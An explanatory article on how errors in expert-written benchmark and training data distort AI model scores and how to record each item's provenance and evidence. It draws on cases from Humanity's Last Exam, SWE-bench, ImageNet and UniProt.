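# Provenance and quality control for expert-validated AI evaluation and training data

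## What expert-validated data is, and how errors change a score

Developers measure what an AI model can do by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests that steer the field as well as measure it. In 1987, poor results on a US defense agency's speech benchmark contributed to a loss of funding for AI research, and in 2012 a neural network's win on ImageNet, a test of image classification, revived interest. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a survey of about 100 critical publications, notes that people also increasingly rely on benchmarks for assurance that a system is safe.

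Expert-validated data consists of questions and answers that specialists have written or checked. Makers of harder benchmarks rely on specialists because far fewer people can check answers in organic chemistry or medical diagnosis than in primary-school arithmetic. Developers also use this data to train models, which learn from the experts' answers. Both uses depend on the answers being right, but few people recheck them. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), labels are frozen at release, and later benchmarks copy them, "errors and all".

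### The parts of an item

Each unit of an expert-validated dataset, called an item, consists of a question or task, a reference answer (also called the answer key), and a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a response matches the reference answer. Some items also include a rationale, which is the written reasoning behind the answer.

One economics question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. In the reference answer, both fall. The grader is a few lines of code that compare the chosen letter with the recorded one. The item has no rationale, but a short one would have exposed the error, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports, so GDP, which measures domestic production, does not change. Liang Yue and Eric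 A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave the question to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that all twelve chose the option in which net exports fall and GDP does not change, an answer that is wrong under the original key.

A flawed item is one whose question, reference answer or grader is wrong, ambiguous or incomplete enough to change the grade. The repair depends on which part is at fault. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. One arithmetic problem says that there are 14 bags of cookies, asks how many bags there are, and has 2 as its answer key. Correcting the key fixes that item. Another problem puts a farmer's cows in ten stalls and then, a sentence later, in twenty. A third asks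 about a curve but leaves out the equations. A new key can't fix a contradictory or incomplete question, and Vendrow and colleagues removed such items.

The grader can fail even when the question and answer key are sound. *MMGist* (2026), which examines benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text, lists synonyms, equivalent mathematical expressions, different rounding and unexpected formats as the usual causes. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each item's problem, answer and rationale separately. It counts a problem as valid if it is consistent and specified well enough to have a unique or properly qualified solution. The answer must be correct for that problem, including its units and the equivalent forms a grader should accept. The rationale must be sound and agree with the answer.

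Coding tasks have the same parts under other names. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. The question is an issue, typically a bug report, together with a snapshot of the whole codebase. The worked solution is the fix that the project's maintainers accepted. The project's tests serve as the answer key. The grader applies the model's changes and runs these tests, without comparing the changes with the maintainers' fix. At least one test must fail before the human fix and pass after it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a later subset, SWE-bench Verified, from which software engineers removed tasks with vague issues or overly strict tests.

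A training example can look almost identical to an evaluation item. Jimenez and colleagues collected another 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 other code repositories and used them to train a model. The issue and the relevant files were the prompt, and the human fix was the demonstration to imitate. They did not require these fixes to come with tests, so a pair may include nothing to check that the fix works. In another common kind of training example, the expert writes a rubric, a list of things a good response must contain, and a grader scores responses against it to produce a reward.

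A model loses a point when a test key contains an error, but the same error in training data teaches it the wrong answer. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect of training errors in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, which studies the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence ("bank" as riverside or as institution). They had frontier models relabel an old training corpus, then retrained three older systems without changing their design. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabeled.

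### Correct answers and traceable answers

An item's provenance is the record of who wrote its key, whether the key came from a textbook or an old exam, and whether anyone has changed it since, and why. Someone who doubts the key to the GDP question would want to see this record. Philippov and colleagues ask for a label-by-label record of "who changed each label, on what evidence", and of how far independent experts agreed.

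Three kinds of checking contribute to the record. In expert review, qualified people check the items before release. An audit is a systematic search for flawed items in a published dataset. Adjudication is a decision by a named person or panel when reviewers or sources disagree.

Zhai and colleagues audited Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions across many disciplines. Outside specialists judged each problem, answer and rationale. Several models then attempted each problem eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts used both kinds of evidence to adjudicate. When they could not decide, they put the item in a separate "uncertain" set and recorded the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Philippov and colleagues used a simpler rule, in which three lexicographers judged each contested label independently and the majority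 decided.

Traceability doesn't guarantee that an answer key is correct, but it makes errors easier to fix. If a key has a signed and dated history, a user can trace an error to the mistaken step and find other items that depend on the same source. A key copied from an unnamed website may be correct, but a user who doubts it has to work the problem out from scratch.

Neither property establishes construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

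### From flawed items to a wrong score

Let r be the share of flawed items in a test. Let a be the model's accuracy on the sound items, and b the rate at which its responses match the flawed keys. The sound items make up 1 − r of the test and contribute (1 − r)a to the score. The flawed ones contribute rb. So:

observed score = (1 − r)a + rb

If one item in ten is flawed (r = 0.10) and a model matches a flawed key one time in twenty (b = 0.05), a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A model with a true accuracy of 0.99 scores 0.896. The second model makes a fifth as many real mistakes, but its published score is only 0.036 higher. A perfect model would score 0.905.

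| True accuracy (a) | Observed score | Share of recorded failures that come from flawed items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.455 | 17% |
| 0.80 | 0.725 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.860 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.896 | 91% |
| 1.00 | 0.905 | 100% |

The last column shows why errors matter most near the top of a test. A weak model's failures are mostly real mistakes. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes but are still marked wrong on flawed items, which eventually account for most of their recorded failures. Vendrow and colleagues examined fifteen older benchmarks that models had nearly mastered and found that, on most of them, label errors explained more than half of the models' failures. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used shared failures to look for suspect questions in medical benchmarks. It flagged for inspection the questions that all twelve models in its main comparison missed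 and on which at least eight gave the same answer.

Models now score very high on many tests. *MMGist* ran twelve models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, and average accuracy exceeded 90% on about half of the items. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the top five models answer 96% to 98% of simple everyday questions correctly on a single attempt. If 2% of a test's items are flawed, they could account for half of the recorded failures at a score of 96%, and all of them at 98%.

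Flawed items do much less harm when scores are further from the top of the scale. An estimated 97.1% of the test labels are correct in *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished talking. A model could score much above that only by agreeing with the labelers' mistakes. The best model in the study scores 86.13%, so there is still room for roughly 11 points of real improvement before label errors limit the score.

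The observed gap between two models' scores is (1 − r) times the gap between their true accuracies, plus r times the difference in their b. If both models match flawed keys equally often, the gap shrinks slightly and their order stays the same. In the table above, where b is 0.05 throughout, the four-point gap between true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.99 becomes 3.6 points. Flawed keys that affect both models equally are therefore mostly harmless when the only question is which model is better.

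However, the handicap is not always the same for every model. When the true gap is ten points and r is 0.10, the order reverses only if the two models' b differ by more than 90 points. When the true gap is half a point, a difference of about five is enough. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a reward model (a model that scores other models' responses during training) that agreed with detected wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. If one item in ten were flawed, that 40-point difference would add four points to its score relative to theirs. A model that answers those items correctly is, in Philippov and colleagues' phrase, "penalized for being right". The likely explanations for the reward model's high agreement are contamination (earlier exposure to the test material) or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

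Errors do not average out over a large test when they are concentrated in one subject. Suppose a benchmark has ten subjects of equal size, and a tenth of its items are again flawed. On a sound test, one model would score 0.90 in nine subjects and 0.99 in chemistry, for an average of 0.909, while a second would score 0.905 in every subject. Both models have the same b. The first model leads by 0.823 to 0.8195 if the flawed items are spread evenly across subjects, but trails by 0.815 to 0.8195 if they are all in chemistry, because the benchmark then no longer measures the only subject in which it was better.

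Real benchmarks have weak spots like this. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-scored models on the subjects with the most errors. In virology, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on the full set of questions and first on the error-free ones. A hospital that used the original virology scores to choose a model for infectious-disease work would have passed over the model that did best on the error-free questions.

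### Flaws that raise a score

So far, flawed items have mostly lowered scores, because a capable model rarely matches a wrong answer key. The distortion in a single score is r(b − a), which is positive when b is larger than a, as happens when the grader accepts wrong answers.

Coding tests are prone to this, because a test suite covers only the cases its author thought to check. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. A generated fix passed the benchmark's tests, so the issue was counted as solved. But in a case the tests did not cover, the generated fix failed to raise an error that the human fix correctly raised.

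*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker case. The benchmark τ-bench simulates airline customer service and deliberately includes impossible requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader also accepted an empty response, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. For the idle agent, a is zero, so its entire score comes from the rb term.

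A test can contain both flaws that reject correct answers and flaws that accept wrong ones. These can offset each other, so the average score may look about right while individual results are badly off. Flaws that accept wrong answers are harder to find because nobody complains about them, whereas a developer whose model loses points on a correct answer has good reason to complain.

Adding more questions reduces random error but not the error caused by flawed items. For a score of 0.86, the random error is about one percentage point on 1,000 items and a tenth of that on 100,000. If the share of flawed items stays the same, the score stays nine points below the true 0.95.

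*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a score for human checkers' mistakes. If a checker accepts a correct response with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, a model with true accuracy θ receives an observed score of sθ + f(1 − θ). If s and f are known and differ, solving for θ gives θ = (observed − f) / (s − f). With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a model that is right 99% of the time appears to be right 94.1% of the time, and the correction recovers the 99%.

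The formula for flawed items inverts in the same way, to a = (observed − rb) / (1 − r). Using it requires knowing r and b, and small errors in them matter. If r is estimated at 0.08 when it is really 0.10, the observed score of 0.86 converts to 0.93 instead of 0.95. On Philippov and colleagues' corrected test, the best model scores 95.6% and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable, so a two-point error would be larger than any difference between them. To estimate r accurately enough, experts have to check items one by one, and by then they have found many of the flawed items and can fix them.

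## Where items come from, and why selecting hard questions concentrates errors

The number of flawed items in a dataset depends on where its makers got the items and which ones they kept. Makers get most items by commissioning them from experts, collecting them through an open call with prizes, taking them from exams or public code repositories, or adapting them from an older dataset.

### Commissioned, harvested and adapted items

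A developer that commissions items knows who wrote each one, when, under what instructions and for how much money, but outsiders know only what the developer publishes. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, domain experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the responses. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends private authorship, despite the expense, because private tasks are less likely to enter training data. However, fewer people can notice mistakes in private tasks, and paid experts do make them. Epoch AI, a research organization, commissioned the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and released a corrected set in June 2026. It had revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues,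 2026).

Exam questions come with an official key, an exam board and a year. Converting an exam into a dataset can introduce errors. Reviewers of *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, found that software had mistaken lists of conditions for answer options and copied "continued on the next page" into questions. Official keys can be wrong too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. Two of the 25 multiple-choice keys in a high-school exam were wrong, one because it listed two sampling methods in the wrong order.

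Some exam questions make sense only to people who took the course. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), all 60 models missed the same 15 questions, most of which asked for the best answer rather than an objectively correct one. In one, candidates must choose whether a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen or a joystick is the typical input device "guaranteed to comply with gaming devices". A candidate who has studied the syllabus may know which answer the examiners want, but it can't be worked out from the question alone.

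For an adapted item, the record often goes back only as far as the older dataset. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes GSM-MC and MATH-MC, which turn two well-known sets of mathematics problems into multiple-choice tests. Both keep the original answers as keys and take their wrong options from the errors of 50 or more open-source models. If an original answer is wrong, this method can make the mistake worse, because a model's correct answer counts as an error and may become one of the "wrong" options.

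### The open call for Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) through an open call. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* set a deadline of November 1, 2024. It offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and people with more accepted questions would be listed earlier.

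CAIS strongly encouraged question writers to have at least five years in a technical job or to be PhD students or above, because it had found that undergraduates tended to write questions that were too easy for the models. Questions had to be the writer's own work, with answers that other experts would accept. Teachers could reuse questions from their own past exams if the public had no access to them.

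*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the rest of the process. Each submission included the question, the answer, a detailed rationale, the subject, and the contributor's name and institution. Before submission, leading models of the time attempted the question. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed.

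The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to human reviewers, who narrowed them to 6,000 candidates. The organizers then published 2,500 and kept a separate private set. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries took part.

Each HLE item started with a named author and a written rationale for its answer, which is a better record than most harvested items have. The incentive was the weak point, because a question that every model got wrong was eligible for a prize whether it was hard or its answer key was wrong, and the contributor could not tell which from the models' failure alone. The organizers did not expect reviewers to verify every rationale in full, so reviewers could also miss a wrong key.

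### Why a difficulty check concentrates errors

A model fails the check whenever its answer differs from the key, even if the model is right. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, of which 500 (5%) have wrong keys, and models solve 85% of the 9,500 sound questions. The check removes those 8,075 and leaves 1,425 sound questions. If no model's answer matches a wrong key, all 500 questions with wrong keys also remain. They now make up about 26% of the remaining 1,925 questions.

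This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Let w be the share of submissions with wrong keys and p the share of sound questions that models solve. Then:

share of wrong keys among survivors = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − p))

With the numbers above, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.26. In the next table, w stays at 5% and p varies.

| Sound questions that models solve (p) | Wrong keys among the survivors |
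|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 85% | 26% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

Removing the questions that models answer correctly concentrates errors more as models improve. Better models answer more of the sound questions correctly, so this filter removes more of them but keeps the questions with wrong answer keys.

The figures in this example are illustrative. In it, 19% of submissions survive, which happens to match the roughly 13,000 questions that came out of HLE's 70,000 attempts. But many other combinations of w and p would also give 19%, and a contributor who reworded a question several times may account for several attempts.

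*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measures the effect on ImageNet, where two teams have had people relabel all 50,000 validation images. By the newer relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 28% among images that a single classifier got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labeled pictures of a single object that none of the models could name, which is what a difficulty check is supposed to find.

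By Guo's figures, about a fifth of the mislabeled ImageNet images passed the strictest check, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. How much selection concentrates errors depends on the ratio between these two survival rates, which is about 12 to 1 here and about 7 to 1 in the example with 10,000 questions.

Anything that brings the two rates closer together weakens the effect. For example, a model may match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's writer or by chance, and the check then discards the question. If models matched half of the wrong keys, the share of surviving questions with wrong keys would fall from 26% to 15%. If the submissions were harder and models solved only 30% of the sound ones, the share would be 7%. Later review could also reduce it from 26% to 12% if reviewers caught 60% of the surviving wrong keys and kept every sound question.

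ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one type of classifier had failed on, may be an example of this. After the model check, human annotators picked out clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimated from one annotator's blind labels that 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. The model check was also unusual because it limited the classifier to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Guo applied the same rule to ImageNet's own images, 24% of the images it kept had wrong labels, far below the 60% that his other results predicted.

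Retries probably increase the share of accepted questions that contain errors. If the models solve a contributor's question, the contributor can rewrite it and try again, and each rewrite is another chance to introduce an error that gets it past the difficulty filter.

Computing answers by program doesn't stop difficulty filters from concentrating errors. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates research questions and calculates their answers automatically, tested two difficulty filters and found identical answers for all 89 questions that both kept. This is some evidence that the arithmetic is reliable, but it doesn't show whether filtering concentrated errors, because a filter chooses which questions to keep and leaves their answers unchanged. Human evaluators judged only 76% of the benchmark's questions valid.

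Selecting questions that experts answer correctly reduces the share of wrong answer keys. GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, includes a question only if two independent experts both chose the answer in the key. A question with a wrong key gets in only if both experts choose the same wrong answer as the writer. This rule also excludes sound questions that hardly anyone except the writer can answer.

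*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 HLE physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard. These errors can't show how much the model check contributed, because they also reflect the later review and the unknown error rate of the original submissions.

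Benchmark makers can also treat a question that every model misses as a warning. *ARCH-B* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers generated 2,200 candidate questions and tested them on four models. All four models missed 147 of the questions, which the makers treated as possibly hard, ambiguous or invalid. They manually reviewed every question that at most two models had solved.

### Why harvested coding tasks go wrong differently

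Coding tasks from GitHub have very well-documented origins because the site keeps the author, date and text of every change, usually with the discussion around it. But the developers wrote the tests for a purpose other than grading AI solutions.

Developers often write tests for one particular change. They know the names of its new functions and which bugs it fixes, so the tests can rely on both. A benchmark then uses these tests to judge every solution, including those from models that see only the issue and the old code.

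OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had filed an issue reporting that pyreverse, a component that draws diagrams of a program's structure, ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this created a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A model can make the diagrams show the type hints correctly and still fail, because the tests stop with an import error before they check any diagram.

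A SymPy task has the reverse problem. The function `nthroot_mod` finds roots in modular arithmetic, where only remainders after division count. According to a bug report, it missed the root zero in some cases. The developer's change fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark's task description contains only the report about the missing zero. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

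OpenAI calls the Pylint tests too narrow, because they require one way of solving the problem, and the SymPy tests too wide, because they require more than the problem does. Both sets of tests worked properly in their original projects, so rereading the code or the project's history for errors would turn up nothing. A reviewer has to compare the tests with the task description and ask whether someone with only the description could pass.

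A difficulty check would concentrate these flaws too, because correct solutions to a flawed task fail every time, which makes the task look hard. OpenAI looked for such flaws in 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious ones in more than half.

### The Leipzig workshop

Stump and colleagues describe a collection whose contributors had less incentive to write questions the models would fail and more pressure to explain the answers. Between April 1 and May 15, 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, most of them during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. The institute paid for external participants' travel and accommodation, but nobody received money for a question.

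A contributor first entered a question and its answer. Five models then attempted it, and the question could proceed if no more than three were right. The contributor then had to write a full solution, with references. Neither the models nor the other contributors saw these solutions, which the organizers required only to make contributors think their derivations through. In several cases, contributors found a mistake in the question's construction while writing the solution and corrected the answer. Many also revised their questions after reading the models' replies.

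Contributors could see each other's questions, and their discussions led to several more fixes, some major. A language model then reviewed the questions and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. After the organizers wrote to the authors, 12 question statements were changed, mostly in minor ways, and 3 questions were removed from the benchmark. During later model runs, authors corrected 4 more answers, 3 of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The authors also rechecked the questions that no model had solved.

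HLE also required written rationales, but this requirement evidently wasn't enough to ensure that they were sound. Zhai and colleagues found that, among the HLE items that failed their first round of checks, the rationale was the part most often invalid or uncertain. HLE's model check compared only final answers, so it could not detect a bad rationale.

The milder check in Leipzig probably also helped, although there was no comparison group to test this. The five models solved 59 of the 100 questions between them, and by September at least one model had matched the key on 99. A model independently reaching a hard-to-guess answer is good evidence that the key is correct. The evidence is weaker for the three answers that authors changed to match a model's, and for several questions that turned out to have few possible answers. Under HLE's rules, an exact-answer question could not have this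 support at submission, because a single correct model response disqualified it.

### What to record from the first day

Some facts about an item's origin are easy to write down at the start and hard to reconstruct later. An item should carry at least these seven fields from the day someone creates it:

| Field | What to record | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Name or stable pseudonym, institution, relevant expertise | Asking about a doubtful key and rechecking the author's other items |
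| Date | When the author wrote the item and its answer | Comparing the item with a model's training period and with later research |
| Route | Commission, open call, harvest or adaptation, plus any difficulty check and the models in it | Judging how strongly selection may have concentrated errors |
| Source | Exact origin of the question, the answer and the grader, each listed separately | Finding inherited mistakes and mismatched parts |
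| Licence | Terms for using, changing and sharing the item | Knowing whether others may publish a corrected version |
| Payment | The amount and what it depended on | Seeing whether the author gained from stumping models |
| AI assistance | Which model wrote, checked or changed which part | Avoiding a test that favors the model behind the key |

HLE's organizers used the author field to help screen questions. They audited a sample before release, identified warning signs such as an author with a low acceptance rate, and used those signs to find other questions to revise or remove.

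Access restrictions can make corrections harder to obtain. Guo plans to release corrected answers for ImageNet-Hard, another set of images that models failed on, as a script that rebuilds the answers from the newer ImageNet relabeling. That relabeling is gated, so anyone who wants the corrections will first need access to it.

The source field needs a separate entry for each part of an item because the parts can come from different places. For the SymPy task, the entry for the question would list one bug report, and the entry for the tests would list a change that fixed three bugs. Anyone comparing the entries could have spotted the mismatch before a model attempted the task.

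## Citing evidence for each answer

An item's source field shows where its answer came from, but a reviewer also needs to know whether that source supports the answer. An entry such as "biochemistry textbook, chapter 4" makes the reviewer search for the right page, which may describe a different species or support only a weaker claim. The reviewer can check the answer much faster if the item's author records the exact claim, the passage that supports it, the source's date and edition, and any contrary evidence.

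### What a useful citation contains

Reference answers are often a single letter, word or number, which can't be true or false on its own, so the author first has to write the answer out as one or more claims. The original key to the GDP question contained two claims, that net exports fall and that GDP falls, and only the first is true. Each claim needs its own support, because an accurate citation about net exports would have left the error about GDP uncorrected.

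The passage should entail the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. A report that a drug lowers blood pressure in rats doesn't entail that it does so in people. A specialist may miss such a gap because they fill it from memory. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes checks designed to prevent this. For the study, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, used software to look for statements in biology papers that other papers contradicted, and human experts checked the results. In one task, five experts divided 30 claims among themselves. For each claim, they received its source text, definitions of its terms and up to 15 extracts from other papers. They could use all of this to understand the claim, but had to base their decision on the supplied literature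 alone.

Dates and editions matter in a citation because knowledge and sources both change. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) describes a reorganization of UniProt, a central public database of proteins. About 125.9 million entries left its main collection in 2025, and the database's managers had marked another 58.8 million for removal in 2026. The protein sequences remain in an archive, but ordinary searches no longer find them. Anyone who looks up an old entry number will also need the release number to see what the item's author saw.

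A note of contrary evidence saves the next reviewer some work, because if a paper contradicts the answer key, the reviewer can see whether the answer's author knew about it and why they preferred another source.

### Answers that don't rest on a publication

Some answers can be derived from facts in the question, as in the GDP item. The record should then contain the steps so that a reviewer can work through them. This only works if the question gives enough information to derive the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* excluded three HLE questions about "pseudo-physics" because their writers had invented the rules of an alternative universe but left them too loose to determine a unique answer, and no published source could supply the missing rules.

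The record for a computation needs to include the program, its inputs and the software versions, so that a reviewer can run it again. A second run will catch a copying mistake or a changed library, but it won't reveal that the program calculates the wrong thing for the question. Similarly, a computer can check every step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the question in English.

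The last kind of legitimate evidence is the expert's own judgment. A mycologist may know from twenty years in the field which of two mushrooms people usually mistake for the other, without having read it anywhere. Outsiders can check this only by asking another mycologist, so the record should give the expert's name, the date, the reasoning and what any other experts said. The record is misleading if the author instead cites a field guide that discusses both mushrooms but never compares them.

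### The FutureHouse audit of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse published a check of the answers to HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature, using both its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent subject experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29%.

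FutureHouse then released a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, with questions whose answers and reasoning had passed both Crow's check and the experts'.

If every contradicted answer were wrong and all the others were right, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 71% on this part of HLE. The share of flawed items could be lower than 29%, because a paper that contradicts an answer may be mistaken or may describe slightly different conditions. It could also be higher, because some of the "nuanced" questions are probably flawed too.

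Ríos blames the difficulty filter and the rules for reviewers, which allowed no more than five minutes per rationale. That is enough time to notice that a rationale contradicts itself, but rarely enough to find and read the relevant papers.

### The noble gas question

One HLE question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a forum discussion of the audit, Metacelsus cites the question as an example of question writers aiming for "gotchas" instead of depth.

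Physicists make oganesson, element 118, a few atoms at a time, and each atom decays in about a millisecond. An author would have to support at least four claims to defend the answer.

The easiest claim to support is that oganesson existed in 2002. A team in Dubna, Russia, produced it in an experiment that year, but announced the discovery only in 2006, and the element got its name in 2016. A chemistry handbook from 2002 would not list it, so the author has to cite a later source.

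It's harder to show that oganesson is a noble gas. It is in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon, but calculations suggest that it would be a solid at room temperature and more reactive than they are. The answer depends on whether a noble gas is defined by its position in the table or by its properties.

The author also has to show that it counts as terrestrial matter. The atoms were certainly on Earth, but tables of the Earth's composition normally cover only natural elements, and the rarest natural noble gas is radon.

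Finally, there must have been less oganesson than radon. This is true but awkward, because an oganesson atom lasts a millisecond, roughly one thirty-billionth of a year, and the Earth contained none at almost every moment of 2002. It's unclear whether an element with no atoms present is the rarest or simply absent.

A citation can show when physicists first made oganesson, but not what the question's writer meant by "noble gas", "terrestrial matter" or "rarest", so the question itself has to be fixed. The obvious fix is to ask for the rarest naturally occurring noble gas, but most chemistry students could answer that, and so could the models that HLE used to screen out easy questions.

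### The HLE team's reply

HLE's organizers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), responded in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the benchmark's answers overall. On a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the rate was 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. They also note that some questions draw on a contributor's unpublished research experience, and they announced HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep revising.

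FutureHouse's 29% is the share of answers that the literature contradicts, while the HLE team's 18% is the share that experts dispute. Experts who learned the same mistake from the same textbook will agree with a wrong answer key that a literature search might expose. But a search can also cast doubt on a correct answer from someone's laboratory by finding papers on a neighboring topic that seem to contradict it. The HLE team's subset also included health questions, which FutureHouse's did not.

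The rule for counting disagreement also matters. Changing the rule raises the figure from 18% to 25%, more than half of the way to FutureHouse's figure, without changing any expert's opinion. Both groups had an interest in the outcome, since FutureHouse builds literature-search tools and the HLE team was defending its own benchmark. Even the HLE team's lower figure for this subset means that experts dispute more than one answer in six.

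### Reviewed and automatic entries in UniProt

Protein databases had a similar problem decades earlier. Laboratories produce protein sequences much faster than anyone can study them, so most descriptions of what a protein does are predictions, and users need a way to distinguish these from findings.

UniProt has two parts for this reason. In Swiss-Prot, which dates from 1986, specialist curators read the papers about a protein and write its entry. In TrEMBL, programs fill in the entries, which are then queued for a curator, though most will never be reviewed. A January 2026 announcement by DDBJ (2026), Japan's public DNA database, lists 574,627 entries in Swiss-Prot and 202,556,314 in TrEMBL. UniProt (2026) reports that the November release of Swiss-Prot added only 332 sequences.

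Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *UniProt* that most of the programs apply rules that transfer a description from well-studied proteins to similar ones. A language model, ProtNLM, has also named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt previously labeled "uncharacterized". Outside researchers can suggest papers and descriptions under their own names, and a curator reviews each submission before it appears.

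Curators also mark the evidence for many individual statements within an entry. According to UniProt's *User Manual* (2025), each mark must include a code for the type of evidence and the source, if there is one. The codes come from the Evidence Ontology, a shared vocabulary described in *Standardized description of scientific evidence using the Evidence Ontology (ECO)*. The vocabulary distinguishes experiments from computations, authors' statements and curators' own inferences.

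The manual's example is the entry for granzyme A, an enzyme that immune cells use to kill other cells. The description of its function has the code for experimental evidence and cites several papers. The location of its active region has a different code, because a program found it by matching the sequence to a known pattern. Curators cite a 2007 paper by Ruike and colleagues as experimental evidence that a steroid drug switches on one form of the enzyme. They also warn that part of the gene sequence in that paper looks like rat DNA, and they list the positions where the sequence conflicts with other sources. They could do both because they attach evidence to individual claims. With one list of references at the end of the entry, they would have had to keep or drop the whole paper.

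Gene Ontology, a related project that records what genes do, has stricter rules about using authors' statements as evidence. *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation* explains that its "author statement" codes cover anything a cited article asserts, even in the introduction. Curators relied on these codes early on to add annotations quickly. The project now discourages them and is replacing them with citations of direct evidence. Benchmark authors can easily make the same mistake of citing an assertion instead of the evidence for it, because a paper's introduction often has the most quotable version of an answer, while the experiment behind it is in another paper.

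Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* warns that users generally can't trace fully automatic statements back to an experiment, even though the statements may ultimately be based on one.

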